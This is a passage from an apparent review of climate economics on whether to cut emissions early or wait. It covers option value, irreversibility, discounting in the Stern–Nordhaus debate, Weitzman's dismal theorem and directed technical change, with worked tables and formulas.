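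Ha-Duong and colleagues suspected that they had understated the case for early abatement, because their model left out how technologies get cheaper with use. Schwoon and Tol later modeled this learning by doing together with inertia and found that the learning had only a small, perhaps negative, effect on early abatement.

### The option value of starting early

Ha-Duong's 1998 paper treated the timing dispute as a calculation of option value. In its model, society follows either an early path with strong cuts or a late path close to business as usual until 2020. It then learns whether climate damage is high or low, and chooses a concentration ceiling of 450 or 550 ppm. High damage is 7.8 times low damage. The central case assumes a 10% chance of high damage, a 4% discount rate and an inertia of 50 years.

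The early path costs 0.51% of 1990 world product more than the late one if society ignores the fact that it will learn, and 0.26% more if it takes learning into account. The difference of 0.25%, or about $50 billion, is the option value of starting early. Ignoring this value would make the extra cost of early action look about twice as large as it is, but the late path is still cheaper when the value is included.

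Ha-Duong then changed one assumption at a time. All figures are percentages of 1990 world product, and a negative net cost means the early path is cheaper.

| Change from the central case | Net cost of early path, ignoring learning | Net cost, expecting to learn | Option value of early path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Inertia of 20 years | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| Inertia of 200 years | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
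| Discount rate of 5% | 2.12 | 1.66 | 0.47 |
| Discount rate of 3% | −13.3 | −3.99 | −9.35 |
| Higher damage overall | −2.41 | −0.79 | −1.63 |
| Lower damage overall | 1.84 | 1.24 | 0.59 |
| High damage only 3.9 times low | 1.27 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 50% chance of high damage | −10.9 | −6.05 | −4.89 |
| 2% chance of high damage | 1.57 | 1.52 | 0.05 |

The option value is positive in six of the ten cases, and Ha-Duong concluded that environmental irreversibility usually dominates. The count is weak evidence for that, since a different choice of cases would have given a different count. The pattern in the signs is more informative, because the option value favours early action in exactly the cases where it looked too expensive and counts against it where it was already the cheaper choice. Being able to correct course in 2020 makes either mistake less costly, so it narrows the gap between the two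 paths whichever is cheaper. It does not change which path is better in any of the ten cases. Ha-Duong attributed this to the all-or-nothing choice; a society that could choose any amount of early abatement might adjust that amount somewhat.

The discount rate matters far more. Even without learning, lowering it from 4% to 3% changes the net cost from 0.51 to −13.3.

The two rows on inertia show that equipment that is slow to change can be a reason to act early. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, state the usual intuition for waiting, which is that a society that has invested too little can simply install more, while one that has invested too much cannot get its money back. But installing more is difficult if the whole energy system takes decades to change. The cars, power stations and suburbs built during the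 delay are sunk investments too, and a society that then discovers it needs the lower ceiling has to replace them in a hurry.

Ha-Duong's figures show this through the value of the news that arrives in 2020. That news has value only if it could change the choice of ceiling. After a late start, reaching 450 ppm may be so expensive that society would settle for 550 whatever it learned. It would then have lost the choice, just as it loses the choice to preserve a forest by clearing it. As inertia rises from 20 to 50 to 200 years, the value of the news after a late start falls from 3.12% of world product to 2.64% and 2.31%. After an early start it rises only slightly, from 2.82% to 2.89% and 2.94%, because the slow part of the adjustment is already under way.

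However, inertia also makes the early path more expensive, and in these runs that effect was larger. When inertia increased from 20 to 200 years, the option value of starting early rose by 0.93 percentage points, while the net cost it had to offset rose by 1.80 points.

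## 1998–2003: Climate policy as an option that can be exercised later

In Ha-Duong's model, society learned the truth on one fixed date. In practice, a government can act in any year, and new information keeps arriving. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, therefore treated climate policy like a stock option, which its owner can use now or keep for later. Using it costs money the owner won't get back and gives up the chance to decide later.

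The pollutant in the model builds up and slowly decays:

dM/dt = E − δM

Here M is the stock, E is yearly emissions and δ is the share of the stock that disappears each year. Each ton in the stock does θ dollars of harm a year. θ drifts at random, for instance because new farming methods make a warmer climate less costly. People know today's θ, but the further ahead they look, the less sure they always are of its future value. At any time, society can pay a one-time sunk cost to end emissions for good.

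In Pindyck's example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year, the discount rate is 4% and the stock decays by 2% a year. The policy costs $2 billion, or k = $6,667 for each ton of yearly emissions it ends. The current value of θ is $20, with a volatility σ of 20% a year and no expected trend. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for carbon dioxide.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis says society should adopt the policy. A ton that does $20 of harm a year does 20/(0.04 + 0.02) = $333 of harm in today's money, since discounting and decay both shrink the later harm. Emitting a ton every year forever does 333/0.04 = $8,333 of harm. Preventing that costs $6,667, and the policy's total net gain is $0.5 billion. The break-even value of θ is $16.

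### How long to wait

Society also has to compare adopting the policy today with adopting it next year or in ten years. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which society watches θ and chooses a trigger, the level at which it will pay for the policy. With a higher trigger, the policy is worth more when society adopts it, but society adopts it later and may never do so.

| Adopt when θ first reaches | Net gain at that moment | Value today of $1 at that moment | Value today of the plan |
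|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (now) | $0.50 billion | $1.00 | $0.50 billion |
| $25 | $1.13 billion | $0.64 | $0.72 billion |
| $32 | $2.00 billion | $0.39 | $0.78 billion |
| $40 | $3.00 billion | $0.25 | $0.75 billion |

The best trigger is $32, twice the ordinary threshold. Society should therefore wait at the present cost of $20, even though the policy would already pay for itself.

The third column equals (θ/T)^γ, where T is the trigger. The exponent γ is the positive solution of ½σ²γ(γ − 1) = r, which is 2 in this example. If b is the harm prevented per dollar of θ, a plan is worth (bT − K)(θ/T)^γ, which is largest when

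**T = [γ/(γ − 1)] × K/b**

The ordinary threshold is K/b, which also equals k × r × (r + δ), or $16. The multiplier γ/(γ − 1) is always above 1 and grows with volatility. Pindyck derives the rule from two conditions. At the trigger, waiting and acting must be equally valuable, and their values must change at the same rate when θ changes. Otherwise society could do better by shifting the trigger slightly.

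Waiting has value because θ may fall. In this example, there is a 37.5% chance that θ never reaches $32, in which case society never spends the $2 billion. The average of θ stays at $20 forever, but only because a few paths rise enormously. The median path halves about every 35 years, and with a volatility of 40% it would halve about every nine years. Part of the apparent value of waiting therefore comes from the model's strong assumption that the problem usually fades away by itself.

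### Where permanence enters

The next table applies the rule to other assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Change from the example | Ordinary threshold | Option threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.0 | $32.0 |
| Volatility of 40% | $16.0 | $59.7 |
| Decay of 1% a year | $13.3 | $26.7 |
| No decay | $10.7 | $21.3 |
| Discount rate of 2% | $5.3 | $14.0 |
| Discount rate of 6% | $32.0 | $56.6 |

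Slower decay lowers the threshold, because each ton does harm for longer. This is how environmental irreversibility favours early action. But slower decay lowers both thresholds in the same proportion, so the multiplier stays at 2. Even if the pollutant never decayed, society should still wait at $20.

Pindyck argues that the imbalance arises because adopting the policy commits society to a whole future path of emissions and its cost, while waiting briefly adds only the emissions from that period. This is the model's central assumption, and it is doubtful for energy. The model treats the policy's cost as the same whenever society adopts it, but inertia in energy makes late cuts more expensive.

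He also argued that policy debates pay too much attention to the discount rate, because its plausible range, about 2% to 5% for climate change, is much narrower than the range for volatility. This is a fair warning against ignoring uncertainty, but the discount rate still matters a great deal in his own example. At $20, society should adopt the policy under either rule if the rate is below about 2.8%, and under neither if it is above about 4.6%, so the option changes the decision only between those rates.

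### Policies that society can withdraw or phase in

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, tried a simpler version of the model in which the uncertainty ends. Society can act now or in exactly ten years, when θ settles permanently at $10 or $30 with equal probability. Waiting is still better, but by only $87 million, compared with about $280 million in the original model.

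An advantage this small is easy to overturn. If decay is 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million. Pindyck noted that the usual estimate for greenhouse gases was even lower, at about 0.5%.

Allowing society to withdraw the policy has a similar effect. If society can recover 90% of the cost after learning that θ is low, acting now is better than waiting by $98 million, and the two break even at about 75%. Recovering that much is plausible if most of the cost is yearly spending that can stop, but not if most of it is construction. Pindyck adds that firms expecting a reversal would put off some investments, which would raise the recoverable share. They would presumably also put off some emission cuts, although in his model emissions fall to zero at once.

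A wider range of outcomes again makes waiting more attractive. If θ will be either $0 or $40, the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million, and slower decay no longer reverses the decision. Only the low outcome matters for this result, because society would adopt the policy anyway if θ turned out to be high.

The all-or-nothing choice matters more for interpreting the result. Pindyck also modeled gradual cuts, each permanent, with each further ton costing more to eliminate. The multiplier then applies to each ton separately. With θ at $20 and the multiplier at 2, ordinary analysis would justify every cut that costs up to $8,333 per ton of yearly emissions, while the option rule would justify every cut up to $4,167. The value of waiting therefore lowers the limit on what society should pay per ton, but society should still make the cuts below that limit immediately.

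Pindyck simulated gradual cuts with a θ that rises by 1% a year on average. Without uncertainty, society would immediately cut emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000 and eliminate the rest over time. More uncertainty makes the first cut smaller. But if society can choose the size of its cut only once, uncertainty makes it wait longer and then cut more.

### Uncertainty about the stock itself

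Pindyck also considered uncertainty about the stock of a pollutant, rather than about how much harm each ton does. He let the stock fluctuate unpredictably and assumed that damage rises with the square of the stock. More uncertainty again favoured delay. In one example with a pollutant that never decays, society should act immediately if the stock does not fluctuate. It should wait until the stock reaches 6.74 million tons if the stock fluctuates moderately, and 16.21 million tons if it fluctuates four times as much.

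Saphores and Carr found nearly the reverse in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Their model also has a lasting pollutant and a sunk cost of cutting emissions. When the stock of the pollutant is only slightly uncertain, more uncertainty can raise or lower the level at which society should act, but when the stock is uncertain enough, society should cut emissions at once.

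The two models differ in how the fluctuations behave. In Pindyck's, they are equally large whatever the stock, so they add the same expected damage whether or not society cuts emissions. In Saphores and Carr's, a larger stock fluctuates more, so cutting emissions also reduces the fluctuations. In one of their versions, if damage rises with the square of the stock, expected damage is proportional to

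1/(r + 2δ − v)

where v is the variance of the yearly percentage fluctuations. With a discount rate of 4% and decay of 2%, fluctuations of 20% a year double the expected damage, and fluctuations of about 28% make it infinite. The cost of cutting emissions stays the same, so at some point acting immediately must be better.

Pindyck saw little empirical support for fluctuations that grow with the stock of pollution. He expected most surprises to come from errors in forecasting emissions, and these need not depend on how much pollution has already built up. If he was right, Saphores and Carr's case for immediate cuts is weak for carbon dioxide. Even so, the two results show that whether more uncertainty favours acting early or waiting depends on what is uncertain and how.

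### A catastrophe that depends on the stock

Society may also face a sudden catastrophe instead of a gradually changing cost. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, modelled one that permanently reduces well-being to zero. Waiting for news then has no option value, because people learn the truth only when the catastrophe happens, when it is too late to respond.

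The effect of a possible catastrophe on climate policy depends on whether people can influence its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A fixed hazard rate works like an addition to the discount rate, since the future may not arrive. If the hazard rate rises with the stock of pollution, however, cutting emissions also makes the catastrophe less likely. But Narain and Fisher found that even then, if a longer-lasting pollutant raises the hazard rate steeply enough, people may prefer to consume more today rather than save for "a tomorrow that may never come."

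Later work added learning. In the two-period model in Fisher and Narain's *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (2003), sunk capital lowered the best early investment in abatement, and a lasting stock of greenhouse gases raised it. A hazard that depended on the stock raised it further, regardless of how sunk the capital was or how long the gases lasted. Sunk capital had the largest effect. In a 2002 version of the paper, the best early investment varied by less than $1.5 billion across all the decay rates tested, but by much more with how easily society could convert the capital back.

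This reversed their earlier ranking, in which a pollutant's persistence affected long-run investment but the irreversibility of capital did not. The most likely reason is that nobody in the earlier model ever learned anything that would make them want to withdraw their investment, so it hardly mattered that they couldn't.

### Attitudes to risk

Pindyck's calculations count only expected dollars. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined how the answer depends on people's attitudes to risk. They imagined two societies that use a free but possibly toxic good over two periods, with damage depending on the total used. Both are equally uncertain today, but one expects better science before the second period. They asked whether that society should use less of the good now than the other.

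As in Epstein's savings example, the prospect of being better off later is a reason to use more today. But society will also react strongly to the news, which makes its future consumption harder to predict, and that is a reason for caution. Caution wins only if

P > 2A

where A is absolute risk aversion, the strength of people's dislike of risk, and P is absolute prudence, the strength of their wish to save when the future becomes riskier. If relative risk aversion is a constant R, then A = R/c and P = (R + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition is simply R < 1, the same dividing line as Epstein's.

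In a simulation with R = 0.5, the prospect of much better information cut the best amount of the good to use today from 10 units to 4. The best amount fell below 2 when society also could not undo that use later, so irreversibility strengthened the case for caution. With R = 2, better information raised the best amount if society could undo its use, and had no consistent effect if it could not.

Estimates of R ranged from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would take a value of about 30, so the condition is hard to meet. Gollier and colleagues also pointed out that many climate models used logarithmic utility, for which R is 1 and the two effects cancel exactly. They suggested this might be why learning hardly mattered in those models. Risk aversion can still itself be a good reason to act early, because the condition concerns only what the prospect of learning adds.

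By 2003 economists had good reason to doubt that either irreversibility generally outweighed the other. Which one mattered more depended on how long the pollution lasted, how much of its spending society could recover, what kind of information it expected to receive and its attitude to risk. Gollier and Treich (2003) concluded that the precautionary principle was efficient only under certain conditions. They also explained why precaution was unlikely to emerge by itself in a competitive economy, or when the pollution was global.

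## 2006–2009: The Stern–Nordhaus dispute and Weitzman's catastrophic tail

In October 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published the Stern Review, a report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern called for strong cuts in emissions, starting almost at once. Most economists who had modelled the problem, including Nordhaus, favoured modest cuts at first and deeper ones over the following decades. The dispute that followed was mostly about how much weight to give to harm a century away, and what to do about a small chance of catastrophe.

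### A steep path and a gradual one

Stern wanted to hold greenhouse gases to about 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent, which counts each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The level was then about 430 ppm. He put the cost of meeting this target at about 1% of world output a year. He estimated that doing nothing would be like losing at least 5% of output every year, and perhaps 20% if he included a wider range of risks.

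The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007) compared the two approaches in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. On Stern's path, emissions fall by about 3% a year, and expected warming reaches about 2°C after a century and eventually levels off at about 3°C. On the gradual paths, concentrations exceed 600 ppm after a century, when expected warming is about 2.5°C, and temperatures keep rising well past 3°C.

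Nordhaus replied in a 2007 review of Stern's report. In his DICE model, the best carbon tax for 2015 was about $35 per ton of carbon, or roughly $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, and it rose steadily afterwards. He called this a climate-policy ramp. He argued that ordinary investment in equipment, technology and education earned more at first, and that deep emission cuts would become the better investment as damages grew.

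### The Ramsey rule

Most of the disagreement comes down to a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

**r = δ + ηg**

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. δ, which stood for the decay of pollution in Pindyck's model, is now the rate of pure time preference, or how much less well-being counts for each year it lies in the future. η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. η also measures relative risk aversion, which determined whether learning favoured caution in the models of Epstein and of Gollier and colleagues.

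| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 |

The same future damage therefore counts about 50 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

Weitzman reduced Stern's proposal to a single trade, in which people give up 1% of output now to avoid losing 5% of output in a century. The benefit for each dollar of cost is

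5 × e^(−100(r − g))

Output grows at rate g, so a 5% loss of output in a century is a larger sum than it would be today. That growth offsets part of the discounting. The next table applies the formula to Stern's values, Nordhaus's values and some mixtures of the two.

| δ | η | g | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | $4.52 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | $1.23 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1.3% | $0.34 |
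| 1.5% | 1 | 2% | $1.12 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | $0.15 |

Abatement is still worthwhile with Stern's values if it costs twice as much as he thought, which Weitzman considered likely, but it isn't worthwhile with Nordhaus's values even if the damage is six times as large.

Nordhaus ran the same test in DICE. When he changed only δ and η, setting them to Stern's values, the best tax for 2015 rose from $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon. That is about $98 per ton of carbon dioxide, close to Stern's $85 estimate of the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more ton. Changing the discount rate thus closed essentially the whole gap in near-term policy. When Nordhaus kept Stern's δ but raised η to 3, the best tax fell back to about $36, so a low δ alone was not enough to justify Stern's policy.

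Tol and Yohe (2006) traced Stern's high damage estimate to the discount rate, to counting risk twice, and to assuming that societies would remain equally vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more. They called the discount rate debatable and the other two choices substandard analysis.

### Should the rate follow ethics or the market?

Stern argued for a low δ on ethical grounds. He saw no good reason to value people's well-being less because they will be born later. He set δ at 0.1% instead of zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will no longer exist, which at that rate adds up to about 10% over a century. His rule still gives less weight to a dollar received by richer descendants, but only through the ηg term.

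The case for a higher discount rate starts with what the money could earn if it were invested elsewhere. At 5.5% a year, $5 grows to more than $1,000 in a century. If spending $5 on abatement today prevents less than $1,000 of damage then, future generations would be better off with the investment. Weitzman also objected that Stern was imposing his own values instead of inferring society's preferences from how people save and invest, as economists are supposed to do.

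This argument assumes that someone will invest the $5, that each generation will pass the proceeds on, and that money can make up for the damage. *Discounting Nordhaus* raises a different objection, from classical growth theory. In that theory, the market return reflects the saving behaviour of capital owners, so a planner who takes preferences from market returns adopts the preferences of that group, not of society as a whole.

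It is also unclear which return to use. Weitzman put the average return on shares at about 7% and the return on short-term US government debt at about 1%. A project should earn 7% if its benefits rise and fall with the economy, but only 1% if they are unrelated to it. Most climate models imply the higher rate because they treat damage as a percentage of output. But Weitzman pointed out that harm to farms, coasts and natural landscapes may have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. If half the benefit of abatement follows the economy, the right discount rate over a century is about 1.7%, close to Stern's.

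That figure is so low because the correct average is of discounted values, not of rates. Someone who thinks Stern and Nordhaus are equally likely to be right would likewise average $249 and $5 to get $127, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1%, not the 3.5% halfway between theirs. Weitzman concluded from calculations of this kind that Stern's rate might prove "more right than wrong". However, the averaging treats the correct rate as an unknown fact, so it doesn't resolve a disagreement about what people today owe to people in the future.

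Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted a δ near zero but criticised Stern's choice of η. He thought a value of 1 showed too little concern for inequality, since it asks fairly poor people today to make large sacrifices for much richer descendants. It also implies that people should save an implausible amount. In a simple model where growth comes only from saving, the best share of income to save is

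s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

If investments earn 4% and δ is 0.1%, a society with η = 1 should save 97.5% of its income. With η = 2 it should save about 49%, and with η = 3 about 33%. Growth from new technology would lower these figures, so 97.5% is not a prediction about real economies. Still, few people would accept what η = 1 implies in this model, and Dasgupta preferred values between 2 and 4.

A higher η can favour early action as well as delay. It lowers the value of protecting future people if they are richer, but raises it if a catastrophe could leave them much poorer. The Ramsey rule with a fixed growth rate leaves out the second possibility, which Weitzman made central to his argument.

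### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what one extra unit of consumption, guaranteed to arrive in about two centuries, is worth today. If consumption is 1 today and C in the future, the extra unit will be worth C^(−η) to the people who receive it. Its value today is therefore proportional to

E[C^(−η)]

A catastrophe makes future consumption, C, very small and an extra unit of it very valuable. Weitzman used the average value of that extra unit across possible outcomes as an indicator of how much society should pay to protect the future.

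If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and its spread is known, the average is finite. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the spreads that fit those observations turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t has fat tails, meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.

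Suppose the best guess is that consumption will stay at today's level, the estimated spread of its logarithm is 0.5, and η is 2. The last three columns below multiply the value of an extra unit of consumption by the probability that consumption falls at least that far. Each figure is the minimum that such outcomes add to the average value of an extra unit.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Spread known | Spread estimated from 11 observations | Spread estimated from 5 observations |
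|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | almost 0 | 0.04 | 80 |
| 0.01% | 100 million | almost 0 | 0.24 | 2,600 |
| 0.001% | 10 billion | almost 0 | 2.7 | 105,000 |

If the spread is known, the products shrink toward zero and the average is only 1.65. But if the spread has to be estimated, the products eventually grow without limit, because the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls. More observations only delay this growth.

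To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. He tied this minimum to a parameter λ, the rate at which society would give up consumption to reduce the risk of its own end. λ resembles the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Weitzman put that value at about 100 times a person's yearly consumption. With η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 1% if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000. Under the dismal theorem, for any finite number of observations, the value of the extra unit grows without bound as λ does.

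The theorem holds only if people remain averse to risk however poor they become, prior beliefs about the spread leave enough probability on very large values, and nothing else limits the possible loss. Even then, it describes a limit, and practical conclusions depend on the numbers. With λ = 100 in the example above, the extreme outcomes add little to the average if people have 11 observations but dominate it if they have 5.

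What society should pay to avoid a catastrophe is similarly sensitive. If the catastrophe has probability p and η is 2, the highest share of its consumption that society should give up to remove the risk is

pλ/(1 + pλ)

Weitzman's example has p = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, which gives 83%. Lowering λ to 100 gives 33%, and also making p ten times smaller gives about 5%. People have little idea what λ should be for a whole civilisation, and not much more idea what p should be.

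### How fat is the climate's tail?

Weitzman based his estimates of p on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He averaged 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007 and took them to imply about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. He then added the carbon dioxide and methane that warming could release from permafrost and other natural stores. This raised his estimates to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, after about two centuries. He called these estimates extremely crude and argued that nobody could give precise ones because the planet had not been through anything similar.

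Later research has made the first step look less alarming. In 2021 the IPCC gave 2 to 5°C as the very likely range for climate sensitivity, although that measure leaves out much of the slow release of natural carbon.

Even extreme warming does surprisingly little harm in many economic models. They commonly assume that warming of T°C divides consumption by 1 + aT². If 3°C of warming reduces consumption by 2%, this formula implies that 10°C reduces it by only 18% and 20°C by 48%. With growth of 2% a year for two centuries, people in the 20°C world would still be 27 times richer than people today. Weitzman thought such temperatures would effectively destroy the planet as people know it. He returned to the problem in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, asking how far quadratic damage and thin-tailed temperature forecasts might mislead policymakers.

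He preferred an exponential formula, but in this example that change alone has little effect. It raises the loss at 20°C from 48% to 59%, which still leaves people 21 times richer than today. Changing how easily extra consumption can make up for a hotter climate has a larger effect. Most models assume it does so easily, which is why Nordhaus could argue that economic growth would offset serious warming. Weitzman reported in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson made this substitution harder in DICE and obtained a much stricter policy without adding any uncertainty.

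### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) explained that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk. He questioned, for instance, a utility function that makes losses near zero consumption infinitely bad. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same function in his own models, so if its behaviour at the extremes was unacceptable, the models' results there were also unreliable.

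Modellers can easily remove the infinity by capping the possible loss or cutting off the tail. Weitzman's most persuasive reply was that the result then depends on where they put the cap, and they have little evidence for choosing that point. This is a reason to be less confident in any single best policy, but it does not justify spending almost everything on abatement, and Weitzman did not claim that it did.

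Nordhaus also disputed how Weitzman had combined the 22 studies. If they are separate measurements of the same quantity, combining them should give a more precise estimate than any one of them. Weitzman thought most climate scientists regarded them as different models, which would not justify narrowing the range so much. He was willing to suppose that the chance of more than 10°C was 2% instead of 5%, but still found that alarming.

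The objection closest to the earlier work on option value was that society could wait, learn whether warming was heading for catastrophe, and correct course. Weitzman agreed that this would work for pollutants such as ozone and sulphur dioxide, which soon leave the air. But carbon dioxide stays far longer, and nobody had a workable way to remove it quickly on a large scale. Relying on a later correction was therefore closer to "an article of faith" than to a conclusion from evidence. He still left open whether people might learn soon enough to change course.

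Another worry is that the argument could justify almost unlimited spending against any conceivable disaster. Weitzman listed several other possible disasters, from asteroids to "runaway computer systems", and suggested judging each by how much people already know about it. Based on asteroid orbits and past impacts, the chance of a very large collision in the next two centuries is about one ten-thousandth of his figure for 20°C of warming. He argued that a gene escaping from genetically modified crops is unlikely to overrun the wild, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations. He admitted that these comparisons rest partly on intuition, but they make the theorem a reason to examine a risk closely rather than an automatic reason to stop.

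Weitzman (2011) continued the exchange in a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck. By then he was more committed to his basic ideas about catastrophe than to the specific mathematics he had used to express them.

### Where option value went

Neither side's main calculation showed how today's best policy changes when people expect to learn more. The Ramsey rule compares a known cost with a known benefit. Weitzman's model has one decision and one uncertain future, and he acknowledged that it left out the option value of waiting and learning. He named both irreversibilities but did not work out which should count for more.

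The discount rate nevertheless changes the balance between sunk costs and lasting damage. Society pays most sunk costs early, so discounting hardly reduces them, but it greatly reduces the weight of damage spread over centuries. In Pindyck's 1998 model, if a pollutant that decays by 2% a year instead lasted forever, the harm from each ton, in today's money, would be 1.4 times as large at Nordhaus's rate and 2.4 times as large at Stern's.

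A low discount rate also reduces the loss from waiting, because later benefits lose less of their value. In Pindyck's main example, the multiplier that option value adds to the ordinary threshold rises from 1.8 at a rate of 5.5% to 3.1 at 1.4%. But the ordinary threshold falls much further, so the yearly harm per ton at which society should act falls from about $50 to about $10. Pindyck's figure of $20 lies between the two, so society should wait at Nordhaus's rate and act at Stern's. Stern's rate can therefore justify early action even in a model designed to show the advantages of delay. The results of later innovation models depend less on the rate, because early policy can also change which technologies become cheap.

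### What economists estimate now

Economists have since moved towards lower rates. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts about the discount rate for long-term public projects. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Most did not derive their answer from the simple Ramsey rule, so they agreed more on the rate than on the reasons for it.

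The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also used a central discount rate of 2% when it revised its social cost of carbon in 2023. Its estimate was $190 per ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, or $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the government group that coordinated such estimates and told the EPA to consider dropping them from federal decisions.

Nordhaus's own model has moved in the same direction. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presented DICE-2023, which gives about $50 per ton for 2020 on its optimal path. Even allowing for inflation, that is several times the roughly $10 in the 2007 version. With a constant discount rate of 2%, DICE-2023 gives about $176, close to the EPA's figure, so the choice of rate still accounts for most of the difference between a moderate estimate and a high one.

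Recent research has also raised estimates of the damage. Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, combined more than 1,800 published estimates with a survey of experts to get an average of $283 per ton for 2020. Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for ocean impacts nearly doubles the social cost of carbon*, added harm to coral reefs, fisheries and ports, which most models had left out. This raised their estimate from about $51 to $97 per ton. Part of the increase came from harms outside markets, such as the loss of marine life that people value but will never use, and extra income may be a poor substitute for such losses.

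## From 2009: Why early climate policy can redirect innovation cheaply

Companies choose what to invent, so if policy changes their choices, early action can make later emission cuts cheaper. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of work since the early climate models, explains that those models, including Nordhaus's, treated technical progress as unaffected by government policy.

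Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues built the best-known model of this process in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), first circulated in 2009. Directed technical change is the theory of how profits and policy steer research towards one technology instead of another. In the model's main case, governments should act strongly and at once, as Stern urged, but only temporarily. Permanent measures, or even an end to economic growth, which they called the Greenpeace answer, are needed only if clean energy cannot easily replace dirty energy.

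### Where the researchers go

The economy in the model produces its output Y from a clean input C and a dirty input D, such as energy from fossil fuels:

**Y = [C^((ε−1)/ε) + D^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))**

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution. If the dirty input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the clean one, businesses increase their ratio of clean to dirty inputs by about ε%. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

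Each researcher picks one of the two sectors and tries to improve a machine used there. A success makes the machine better by a fixed proportion, so new research builds on whatever the sector has already achieved, and it earns the inventor a temporary monopoly. If success is equally likely in both sectors, three things determine which one pays better:

clean profit / dirty profit = price effect × market size effect × productivity effect

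The price effect favours the backward sector, whose product is scarcer and more expensive. The productivity effect favours the advanced sector, where the same percentage improvement is worth more. These two effects almost exactly cancel, which leaves the size of the market. When the inputs are substitutes, the more advanced sector employs more people and buys more machines. Let a be the productivity of clean technology as a fraction of dirty technology's, and α the share of income spent on machines. Then, apart from a small correction for progress in the current period,

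**clean profit / dirty profit = a^((1−α)(ε−1))**

The next table applies this with α set to one third, as in the paper, and clean technology half as productive as dirty. The last column gives the eventual growth of dirty production if all researchers work on clean technology and it improves by 2% a year.

| ε | Profit from clean research, relative to dirty | Long-run growth of dirty production |
|---|---|---|
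| 0.5 | 126% | 0%, but the whole economy stops growing |
| 1.25 | 89% | 0.3% a year |
| 3 | 40% | −2% a year |
| 10 | 1.6% | −11% a year |

When ε is 3, clean research earns only 40% as much as dirty research, so nobody does it. Only dirty technology improves, which makes clean research even less profitable the next year. Without policy, dirty production grows until the environment can no longer recover.

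### A subsidy that can end

A government can break this pattern with a subsidy that makes up the difference in profit. In the example with ε at 3, the subsidy has to add about 152% to the profits from clean research. Clean technology then improves by 2% a year while dirty technology does not improve, so the required subsidy shrinks. The next table compares starting the subsidy now with starting it after ten more years of dirty research.

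| Year | Subsidy needed if it starts now | Subsidy needed if it starts in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152% | – |
| 10 | 94% | 228% |
| 20 | 49% | 152% |
| 30 | 14% | 94% |
| 40 | 0 | 49% |
| 50 | 0 | 14% |

If the subsidy starts now, clean technology catches up after 35 years, and from then on researchers choose to work on it without the subsidy. If it starts in year 10, clean technology catches up in year 55. Waiting ten years delays the end of the subsidy by twenty years because dirty technology improves in the meantime, which leaves clean technology further behind.

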